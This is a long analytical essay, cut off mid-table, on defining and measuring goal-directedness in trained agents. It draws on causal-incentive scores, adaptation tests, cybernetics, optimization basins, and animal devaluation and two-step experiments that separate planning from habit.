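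The verdict also depends on the choice of devices. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the devices include all computable programs and the prior ignores running time, then one device is an interpreter that can run any agent. An agent's description as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of that interpreter. They suggest a prior that penalises slow programs, which weakens this equivalence. They also chose a short list of goals by hand. If the list had included a constant reward, every action would have been optimal for that goal.

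### A different goal or a simple habit

If the candidate goals include moving right, the CoinRun agent remained goal-directed when the coin moved. Its MEG score for getting the coin would fall in the test levels, while its score for moving right would stay high. A sceptic could reply that "run right and jump when something is in the way" is a habit that hardly counts as a goal. A level where the only route to the right-hand end starts with a long detour to the left could help distinguish a goal from a habit. A planner with the goal of moving right would take the detour if its world model covered it, while an agent with the habit would probably get stuck.

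A maze experiment by the same researchers comes closer to this test. They trained an agent with cheese always in the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese, and the agent still went to the corner. Heading up and right is usually not enough to get there, because mazes have dead ends and force detours. But the researchers generated the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which in its standard form produces mazes without loops, so a program that just followed the wall on one side would also reach the corner eventually. The length of the agent's routes would therefore be better evidence of goal-directedness than its arrival.

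More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether agents show any consistent goal in unfamiliar situations. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Twelve agents had one target, and the other 96 had one target followed by another. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and some of the objects had colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

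Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents without a goal for these mazes might have chosen erratically, so this is good evidence that the agents' preferences were fairly coherent. It is weaker evidence of planning, because a network that moves towards whatever looks most like a red cross would also rank objects consistently.

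Twelve agents shared each final target of the two-stage training, but they still placed some value on features of their first targets, so agents with the same final task could prefer different objects later. Brown and Young found that shape tended to matter more than colour, but in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It would have been hard to predict which feature an agent would favour from knowing that it was good at its training task.

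### Doing well on many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a score that does not require a guess about the policy's goal. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to choose an action at random for each state. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then find an optimal or near-optimal policy for it. The score of a policy π is:

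G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

Ten states and four actions allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. If the random-reward method produces a particular policy once in 100,000 draws, that policy scores about 10.5. A policy scores well if it is near-optimal for many rewards, though a reward that nearly any policy satisfies adds little to any one policy's score. Another version uses sparse rewards, most of them close to zero, which should favour policies that look further ahead.

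Going through all the rewards is impractical, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to guess which method produced a given policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from random rewards, then G = p/(1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 small generated worlds. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever, which was more common with random actions. Policies from random rewards tended to pass through states with more ways out. The classifiers failed to distinguish sparse rewards from ordinary ones in these worlds. In worlds with less structure, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which left little for a classifier to detect.

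Unlike MEG, this score does not depend on where the system starts or which states it visits often, because a policy here is a full list of actions, one for each state. The score can therefore reflect mistakes in states that never came up in training. But a repertoire that matches a planner in every state on the list gets the same score as the planner. Xu and Rivera also say that a policy that is good at many rewards would need to adapt to new circumstances, but a fixed list of actions can be optimal for many rewards without changing when the reward does.

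They tried a looser version on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies on maths problems, computing the training loss from one random token, ten random tokens or all of them. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations on one set of problems put the copies in the right order on another set. The training method had evidently left a trace in the models, but this doesn't show that the trace has anything to do with pursuing goals, since all the copies learned to predict text.

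### Is any such score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard support their claim that no such score is objective with several variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition, unless properly qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

This argument does not work against MEG, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are equal, but only because they all score zero. The example does show that a hungry mouse and an indifferent one are indistinguishable in an empty grid, and a tester would have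 to add cheese to look for a difference. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this when they say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone, which they acknowledge is not a challenge to MEG. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, and suggest that the result depends on what "affecting" the utility means. But if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy chooses every move with equal probability, so the score is again zero. The score could be positive only if the utility also depended on something the mouse controlled, such as the direction it moved in. Rajcic and Søgaard describe this group of problems as technical and easy to address, partly by adjusting for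 what the system is capable of.

Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is harder. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the causal graph contains a loop, and the usual scoring methods fail or become extremely slow. However, if the second mouse's policy is fixed, it is just another part of the first mouse's environment, and the first mouse has a definite score, though that score may change if the second mouse learns to bluff. Even when a score is hard to compute, that doesn't show that there is no score, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

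The strongest remaining objection is that behaviour may not show how specific a goal is. The mouse's goal could be to eat cheese, this particular cheese, or anything that stops it from being hungry. Behaviour can sometimes help distinguish such goals. MacDermott and colleagues rewarded a policy for reaching any of four squares in a small grid with a cliff. The optimal policy scored 18.9 for that goal, but 35.4 for the best utility function their algorithm found, because it always headed for the nearest squares. A narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the one it was optimal for. But if a grid only ever contains cheddar, "eat cheddar" and "eat cheese" get the same score. Adding mozzarella could separate those two goals, but the same problem would arise with brands of mozzarella, and no finite set of tests rules out every finer goal.

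This is a good reason to doubt that a mouse has exactly one correct goal, but less of a reason to call the scores subjective. Two researchers who agree on the layouts, their frequencies, the available moves and the utility function will both get 0.19 for the 80% mouse. If they disagree about which layouts to include, they are measuring different things. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. For the repertoire mouse, that would mean reporting its score of 0.69 and that it had seen all the layouts before.

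## A thermostat and a frozen network: goal-directedness as adapting to a changed world

Kenton and colleagues criticise the test in *Agents and Devices* because it considers only what a system actually does, and so may mistake a lucky fit for a goal. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because in a wider pipe it would stay the same size and let the water past. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

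MacDermott and colleagues' score for the mouse and its cheese is defined for one fixed environment, so it cannot capture this difference. The new definition depends on what would happen in a second environment.

### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it.

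If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds in the remaining cases, so its probability of success is 0.30. In general, the probability of success is higher for right than for left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below.

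| No slip (p) | Cheese on right (q) | Right succeeds | Left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% |

If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, an agent that knows about the move switches to left. It also switches if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips. If both changes happen at once, it should keep choosing right, as it should if q only falls to 0.6. So a tester who sees no switch learns something only if the change made a different action best.

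### Changes before and after the policy is set

Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable in their causal model a "mechanism variable", which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is p, the mechanism for its success is q, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. To find out whether the mouse is an agent, they change p or q and check whether the decision rule changes too.

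The mouse can take a change into account only if the change comes before the mouse settles on a policy. After that, the policy stays the same even if it no longer makes sense. A mouse that has settled on going right will get the cheese only 30% of the time after an unannounced move, and so would the cleverest planner in its place.

Suppose the mouse goes through hundreds of trials and can learn only from earlier ones. If the cheese's usual location changes in all of them, the mechanism has changed, and the mouse can discover this. But if the cheese moves in only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse can't adapt because the trials it learned from didn't include the change.

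The definition therefore requires the system to be aware of the change. Otherwise, a person who didn't know about it would fail the test. This requirement means the tester has to decide what counts as making a system aware. Telling a person is enough, and a mouse can learn from repeated trials, but it is less obvious what would count for a rock or a neural network.

The same method can help identify the system's goal. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. An agent whose goal is cheese then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses a similar natural case, which the philosopher Larry Wright described in 1973. Freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they are tracking the light,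 even though they benefit from something that normally accompanies it. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha suggests it is more likely something like avoiding predators.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a unit that cools. On a cold day, the existing thermostat turns the unit on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the unit on. It does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the unit, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

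They reach the same verdict about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The learned policy generally isn't an agent, because it is frozen and won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

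On this account, a policy considered alone usually isn't an agent, and doing well in training doesn't make it one. But this answer is of little use to someone who has to deal with the policy after training has ended. A passer-by who reaches for a delivery robot's off switch wants to know what that robot will do, and it doesn't help much to hear that its developers would have trained it differently if pavements had been different.

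In other cases, the larger system is the one to worry about. Kenton and colleagues discuss a service that recommends content and learns to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. Companies commonly fit such user models to data on past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to the recommended content, the data would change, and so would the user model and then the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the service is therefore influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way, though an earlier analysis had called this design safe on the grounds that the service had no incentive to change them. A frozen copy of the recommender might show no sign of this goal-directedness between training rounds.

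Even the training process can be more than one agent. In a simple version of the actor-critic method that trained the CoinRun agents, the actor follows the critic's advice. If actions start to have different effects, only the critic responds directly, and the actor carries on as before unless the critic's advice changes. Kenton and colleagues find two agents, one whose goal is to follow advice and one whose goal is to give accurate advice. If they leave the critic out of the diagram and consider only actions, states and rewards, they find a single agent whose goal is to get reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate.

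### A frozen policy that can find out

A frozen policy cannot change its parameters, but it may still receive information about a change in its environment. For example, a frozen network could control the mouse and read a card in the mouse's square that shows where the cheese usually is. The network sends the mouse right if the card reads "right" and left if it reads "left", so the mouse switches sides when somebody moves the cheese and replaces the card.

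Whether the mouse's policy has adapted depends on how we describe the setup. If the card is part of what the policy observes, the network is applying the same rule as before, and that rule already covered both cards. If the card is only how the mouse finds out q, its decision rule has changed from "go right" to "go left". The same ambiguity applies to the tic-tac-toe program that received the winning lines as an input. Kenton and colleagues seem to need the second description for people, since they count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell them in words about a change.

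The policy could also find out for itself. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, using the rewards so far to guide each choice. Kenton and colleagues' procedure classifies these choices as an agent's decisions, although the algorithm's code never changes. A frozen network with a memory could also learn from rewards within an episode. If it tried each side of the icy grid five times and then kept to the more successful side, choosing at random after a tie, it would settle on the better side about 90% of the time. It would have little chance to learn in an episode of only two or three moves, so whether it counts as goal-directed depends partly on the episode's length.

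None of this requires planning, because the network with the card needs only two stored responses. If the card also stated whether the mouse usually slipped, four would be enough to make the best choice for every p and q. A set of stored responses can therefore count as an agent under this definition, as long as it includes one for each announcement. To distinguish it from a planner, a tester would have to announce a change it has no response for, perhaps by altering a language model's beliefs about its task in a new way.

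### Torpedoes, kidneys and marbles

The idea that a system's goal can be seen in how it responds to disturbances is much older. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying purpose through a system's inputs and outputs alone, deliberately leaving out its internal structure. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms.

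Rosenblueth and colleagues do not consider a clock purposeful, because its orderly movement does not lead to any particular final condition. Nor do they consider a gun purposeful, since someone can fire it at random. But they do consider a target-seeking torpedo purposeful, because it uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error. They call this negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog shows no such correction, because it is over too quickly for new signals to guide it.

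The torpedo is a frozen policy in the modern sense. It follows a target that turns, but if a mechanic connected its rudder backwards, each correction would make the error larger. A thermostat likewise copes with a cold night but not with a heater that cools. Both devices pursue goals by the 1943 standard, but neither is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' standard. The two accounts agree about how a thermostat behaves, but the first concerns disturbances to the temperature, while the second concerns disturbances to the effect of the thermostat's own action.

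Feedback can fail even under ordinary disturbances. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots badly when the light changes direction. The overshoot produces an even stronger signal to turn back, so the machine swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with cerebellar disease who tries to drink a glass of water, presumably with the same purpose as anyone else, but spills it because the hand shakes more and more on the way up.

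Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel, turned the idea into a general account meant to cover people, organisms and machines. Nagel required plasticity, meaning that a system can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistence, meaning that it adjusts when something threatens to stop it. A standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys and muscles change how fast they remove water from the blood or release water into it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau reports that the definition only requires the system to adjust "within limits". Blood needs this qualification because no one's kidneys can make up for a few days without water.

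But a marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if nudged. Nagel tried to exclude it by requiring that independent variables govern a goal-directed system. Bedau replied with examples of pendulums. One hangs from a balloon, so that air pressure as well as gravity affects it, and another has a steel bob with a magnet underneath, so that two separate forces return it to the centre. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

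Nagel later suggested that the corrections must come from the way the system is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. For example, the Watt governor that regulates a steam engine stops responding to the engine's speed when disconnected. Bedau points out that a marble also stops returning to the bottom of its bowl when the bowl shatters.

The adaptation test may do better with the marble. Kenton and colleagues count a response as an agent's decision only if the response stops once the action has no further effects. An ideal mouse would stop responding to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affected where it went. Now suppose a hand catches the marble as soon as it starts to move and always puts it in the same place. The marble will still start downhill, and will start in a new direction if someone tilts the bowl, so its response doesn't count as a decision.

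### Looking for the goal inside

Okasha doubts that any version of the behavioural account has succeeded. A process's actual behaviour does not determine what its goal is, if it has one. Some goals are impossible to reach, as when a salmon returns to a stream that has dried up, so no signal from the goal can be guiding the fish. People often give up or change their minds instead of persisting, yet nearly everyone classes deliberate human action as goal-directed. Okasha allows that appealing to hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it better to appeal directly to something inside the system, such as a state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about.

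Portia spiders, which stalk their prey, are a good reason to want this. They detour around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of the prey, and they appear to scan the terrain before setting off. According to Okasha, experiments show that they choose their direction from moment to moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, rather than by planning. A researcher who varied only the position of the obstacles could easily mistake the spider for a planner.

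Inner representations are harder to use as a criterion than this example suggests. On Okasha's account, a system can produce goal-directed behaviour by comparing a representation of the goal with the actual state and then changing the actual state. A thermostat with a dial set to 20 degrees arguably does this. If so, it has a represented goal but still cools the room further when someone swaps the heater for a cooler. A represented goal may show what the system is trying to achieve, but predicting which changes it can handle also requires knowing what it represents about its own actions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes combining the two approaches, using interventions to find mechanisms that really store and stabilise information about a goal.

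### Optimizing systems and their basins

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) returned to the older idea without requiring feedback or an agent. An optimizing system moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not part of such a system, because the water starts in the target set and does not tend to return if some of it gets out.

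One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it can recover. Flint gives the basin, the set of estimates it can recover from, as every number the computer can represent, but this is too broad for the program as written. If the new estimate is −1, the program settles on −1.414, the negative root. If it is 0, the slope is zero and the program stops there. If it is 100, the first correction takes it to about −3,899, and the estimates keep getting further from the answer. The program reliably returns to the positive root only from estimates above 0 and below about 15.8. It does tend to recover, but from fewer changes than Flint's description implies.

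Flint says such limits exist in general: "All optimization basins have a finite extent." A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom, but a barrier can stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift the ball over the barrier. But a tiny change to the robot's code can disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint measures robustness by how many ways one can disturb a system and how large a disturbance it can absorb. By this measure, the difference between the ball alone and the ball with a robot is a matter of degree, and so is the difference between the scripted delivery robot and the one that replans.

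This definition covers whole systems, such as a robot together with its valley. Kenton and colleagues find the proposal insightful but object that it leaves open which part of the system is the agent. Flint thinks this question often has no answer, as with a tree that regrows after someone cuts it down. The definition also includes the ball and the marble. *Defining optimization* describes this as a general difficulty, because most definitions include any system that settles into a stable state, but most people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive.

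### Which changes to include

All of these accounts need a range of changes, but adding changes to the range makes Nagel's test harder to pass and Kenton and colleagues' test easier. Nagel requires a system to cope with every disturbance within the limits, while Kenton and colleagues' procedure only has to find one change to which the decision rule responds in the right way.

"All possible changes" is therefore too broad a range, whether a system has to adapt to every change or only to one. If it has to adapt to every change, nothing passes. Suppose the mouse's card reads "right" in two worlds, but in the second the card is wrong and the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that goes right with probability a gets the cheese with probability 0.3 + 0.4a in the first world and 0.7 − 0.4a in the second. It can't guarantee more than 50%, which it could get by ignoring the card and tossing a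 coin. If one successful adaptation is enough, almost anything passes once every way of informing the system is allowed. Retraining a frozen network would count as telling it about the change, and replacing the rock with a bigger one might too.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure produces a fully correct diagram if the tester can replace each variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of its causes and every agent responds optimally. Real mice don't always respond optimally, but the procedure can still identify a decision if some available change alters the best policy and the agent can respond to it.

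The purpose of the test justifies excluding some changes. A change is uninformative if the same action remains best, if the goal becomes unreachable whatever the system does, or if the system has no way to detect the change. Any further limits need a different justification.

One option is to use the conditions that shaped the system. The kidneys' range would then be the amounts of drinking and sweating that our ancestors' bodies had to cope with. But for a trained policy, this range is the training distribution, where the scripted robot does as well as the one that replans. Another option is to look for standards in how a system organises its own behaviour. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat error as a failure of coordination among an organism's goals and its patterns of perception and movement. They apply this to infants who keep reaching for a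 toy in its old hiding place after watching someone hide it in a new one. The infants still count as goal-directed, because the mistake is a conflict within their own organisation. It is less clear what would provide such a standard for a frozen network that sorts parcels.

What counts as the decision and the goal also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. A modeller who includes all three finds that the designer chooses a blueprint in order to get correct readings. One who leaves out the blueprint finds that the thermometer itself is the decision, and one who leaves out the readings finds that the goal is a certain kind of thermometer. None of the three modellers has made a mistake, but they would test different changes.

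The range of changes to test can usually come from the decision someone has to make, as with the tournament organiser who might reverse the rules of tic-tac-toe. Before testing, that person should list the possible changes, how the system could learn of each one, and how much time it would have. If a tenant wants to know whether the flat will stay warm until spring, the list only needs outdoor temperatures, and an ordinary thermostat may well pass. The same thermostat will fail if the landlord plans to replace the heater with a heat pump that can also cool, because the list should then include a reversed heater.

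## Rats, mice and people after rewards or routes change

Kenton and colleagues' test is to change what an action does and see whether the policy changes too. Psychologists have run similar tests on animals for decades, but a rat, unlike a thermostat, can learn during the test. If its behaviour changes, it may have planned or it may just have picked up a new response. Psychologists therefore use revaluation: after the rat has learned a task, they change the value of an outcome, or the route to it, before the test, then watch what the rat does before it can learn anything more.

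### Food that a rat no longer wants

In a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then paired one kind with an injection that made the rats ill. Later they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets earned by pressing pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones.

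None of these rats had ever pressed the lever and received food it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation. They consider lever pressing goal-directed if it declines afterward and a habit if it doesn't.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that produce pellets of different flavours. The experimenter makes one flavour unwanted and then lets the rat press either lever, again without delivering any food. The second lever is a control, because a rat that had merely become less hungry or less active would press both levers less.

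The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test, because otherwise a rat that plans nothing could look like a planner. Suppose such a rat stores one number for each lever, and each press moves that lever's number a tenth of the way towards the value of what the press delivers. After training, both numbers are 10, and then the flavour from one lever drops in value to −5. If the levers still delivered food, ten presses on that lever would lower its number to about 0.2 while the other stayed at 10, so the rat would prefer the other lever. If no food arrives, ten presses on each lever lower both numbers to about 3.5, and the rat has no preference.

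The test has to come before any relearning. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that planners and learners with stored values then differ categorically, not just in how fast they learn. A planner that has found out about the change can choose correctly on the first trial, but a learner with stored values generally has to travel from the place of the test to the place of the change first.

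A related test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as good as before but weakens the effect of pressing the lever on whether food arrives. Suppose a rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise. The experimenter then also delivers food in 5% of the seconds in which the rat doesn't press. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a rat that presses to get food has no reason to keep pressing.

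Relearning is harder to prevent in this test, because the rat has to experience the free food to notice the change. A rat that stored one value for pressing and another for waiting would learn that waiting brought just as much food, and it might also stop pressing eventually. The test is therefore more informative if it ends with a session without food.

### Two days of practice or seven

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, tested mice in a frame that held their heads still. Pressing one of two levers earned a sip of diluted Ensure, a nutritional drink, in chocolate for some mice and vanilla for others. At first every press earned a sip, but later a press did so only after an unpredictable wait, which averaged 15 seconds for one day and 30 seconds after that. One group trained on the 30-second schedule for two days and the other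 for seven. The groups performed similarly in the sessions they had in common.

Each mouse then took the devaluation test twice. Before one test, it had 45 minutes to drink as much as it liked of its own flavour. Before the other, it had the same access to a second flavour, to control for general fullness. During each test, it had access to the levers for ten minutes but received no drink.

Among 27 mice, those with two days of practice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for (p < 0.0001). Those with seven days pressed about as much whether or not they had filled up on that flavour (p = 0.63).

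The researchers also reversed the lever's effect. For an hour, a drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait, so a mouse got the most drinks by not pressing. The mice with seven days of practice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, in a ten-minute test without drinks. This result is weaker evidence about planning, because an hour of real drinks gave a mouse time to learn by trial and error not to press. The mice with less practice may have had a weaker habit to unlearn.

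The most informative experiment tested the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to habits. Manusky and colleagues used a virus to make neurons there sensitive to an inhibitory drug, and gave the drug before each test. Control mice received the drug and a virus without this effect. The comparison included 39 mice, and some of the controls were also in the group of 27. After seven days of practice, control mice still failed to adjust (p = 0.26), but mice with the region inhibited pressed less after filling up on their own flavour (p = 0.01).

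The mice must already have known which flavour the lever produced, since the drug can't have taught them, and the habit apparently kept them from using that knowledge. So the same mouse contains something like a repertoire and something like a planner, and which one controls the lever can depend on a week of practice or on a drug. The delivery-robot software similarly combined planned paths with fixed recovery moves, but its programmers had decided when each part would take over.

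### Other reasons to press or to stop

A mouse might fail to adjust for reasons other than habit. It might be unable to tell chocolate from vanilla, for example, but when Manusky and colleagues let eight other mice fill up on one flavour and then offered them both, the mice drank more of the other flavour. A mouse might also have drunk too little beforehand to make a difference, but consumption did not differ between the groups.

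A mouse might also plan with a crude world model in which the lever produces "a drink" rather than "chocolate". It would then keep pressing after it had drunk its fill of chocolate, for as long as it wanted any drink at all. The drug experiment makes this explanation unlikely here, because inhibiting one region would hardly have added the flavour to the model. In studies without such an experiment, this explanation would be difficult to rule out.

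A mouse could also pass the test without planning if its repertoire responded to more features of the situation, such as how full it was. The mice drank throughout their hour-long training sessions, so towards the end they were presumably pressing while partly full of their own flavour, and they could have learned to press less in that state. This probably doesn't explain the results, since the mice with seven days of practice had the most opportunity to learn such a response and were the ones that failed.

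### A task with common and rare transitions

Devaluation takes long training and produces only one or two measurements per animal. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task to get similar information from many quick choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes the original version. A player first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state a 70% of the time (the common transition) and to state b 30% of the time (the rare transition). Option B reverses these percentages. In each state the player chooses again between two options, whose probabilities of reward drift between 25% and 75%.

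Suppose a player picks A, lands in state b through a rare transition and wins. A player who only stores how often A and B have led to wins will now be more likely to pick A. A planner will be more likely to pick B, because it now values b more and B usually leads there.

| What happened after the last choice | Stored values favour | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Same choice | Same choice |
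| Rare transition, win | Same choice | Other choice |
| Common transition, no win | Other choice | Other choice |
| Rare transition, no win | Other choice | Same choice |

Planning is identified by a win having a different effect on the next choice depending on the transition. People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. They are more likely to repeat a choice after a win overall, but this effect also depends on the transition.

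Researchers often treat the unplanned part of this mixture as habit, but Akam and colleagues mention a proposal that it comes from planning whole sequences of actions. A player who decides on "A, then the left-hand picture" and wins may want to repeat both choices. They would then choose A again even after a rare transition, even though they had planned the sequence.

A player may also have little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won 55.7% of trials in the original task, and a learner that relied on stored values won 55.8%. Kool and colleagues independently simulated a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, and planning made practically no difference to winnings in any of them. They then designed a version in which planning increased winnings, and people planned more without being told to. So someone who doesn't plan in the original task may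 still be capable of it.

### Four stored rules that look like planning

Animals are less patient than people with a task in which effort barely increases reward. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simplified version with a clearer difference between good and bad choices. Each first choice leads to its usual second state 80% of the time, and the animal has no further choice to make there. One second state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version planning is more successful, winning a reward on 64.9% of trials compared with 59.4% for relying on stored values.

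The change also made the learner with stored values seem to plan, although it ignored transitions completely. Rare transitions with a win made up 16% of trials when its last choice was the bad option and 4% when it was the good one. For rare transitions without a win, the figures were 4% and 16%. A learner that picks the good option usually already values it more highly, so it tends to stay after a rare transition without a win and switch after a rare transition with one. This pattern comes from the values the learner had stored before the trial, but it looks like an effect of the transition. Researchers can correct for it by including in their statistical analysis whether the choice was the good one, which removed the false sign of planning in the simulations.

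The correction doesn't help against a cleverer repertoire, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue". This learner treats the end of the last trial as a cue for the next choice. It eventually stores four responses:

- After a win in a, choose A.
- After a win in b, choose B.
- After no win in a, choose B.
- After no win in b, choose A.

These four rules agree with the planner's preferences in every row of the table above. If the learner picks A, lands in b and wins, it picks B next without predicting where B leads. It also does fairly well, winning about 60% of trials, because within a block of 50 trials the rules pick the good option 80% of the time, whichever state the last trial ended in. Once the learner has these rules, it never has to change them when the good and bad states swap roles.

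A tester can distinguish this learner from a planner by checking whether earlier trials affect its choices. The four rules use only the last trial, while a planner's choice also depends on wins and losses several trials ago, with older trials counting gradually less.

But a repertoire can also have a longer memory. The "latent-state" learner in the same simulations assumes that either a or b is currently the good state, and estimates the probability of each. If it starts at 50% and wins in a, the probability that a is the good state rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. A second win in a raises it to 94%, ignoring the small chance that the states have just swapped. The learner then usually makes the choice stored for the more probable state, A for a and B for b. Its behaviour resembled the planner's in both analyses, and it won about as often.

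Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the latent-state learner from the planner by fitting both models to the simulated choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each. People typically play about 200 trials. The researchers think such strategies are unlikely in most human studies, because the players know how the task works beforehand and have little time to discover a shortcut. This reasoning doesn't apply to animals that have trained for months. People may also develop shortcuts with practice. Doing a demanding second task at the same time normally disrupts planning in the two-step task, but after substantial extra training, people's choices still looked planned when they did both.

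One remedy is to change where the first choices usually lead, so that A becomes the usual way to b. "After a win in a, choose A" is then a bad rule. A planner that tracks the transitions can adjust its choices. A repertoire would need to distinguish at least four situations, one for each combination of which state is good and which option usually leads there. A designer could supply those too, just as someone could enlarge the tic-tac-toe table to cover new rules.

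### A stored map of where routes end

The learners so far have stored responses or the values of choices. It is also possible to store where each choice leads in the long run and to leave the values open. This is the successor representation. It consists of a table M, in which M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to state s′ that the learner expects when it starts from s, usually with less weight on visits further in the future. A separate list R contains the reward in each state. The value of starting from s is:

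V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

with the sum over all states s′.

For example, suppose one route goes from state 1 through 3 to 5, where there is a reward of 10, and another goes from 2 through 4 to 6, where the reward is 1. If we ignore the discount for distance, M(1, 5) = 1 and M(1, 6) = 0, so V(1) = 10. Similarly, V(2) = 1, so the learner prefers to start from 1.

Now the learner goes away from the starting states and gets some experience that begins at 3 and 4. There are two possible changes:

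1. The rewards swap places, so 5 is now worth 1 and 6 is worth 10.
2. The rewards stay where they were, but the links change, so 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5.

In both cases, starting from 2 is now better than starting from 1. The learner then has to choose between them without having returned to either.

| Value of starting from 1 and from 2 | Stored values only | Successor representation | Planner |
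|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
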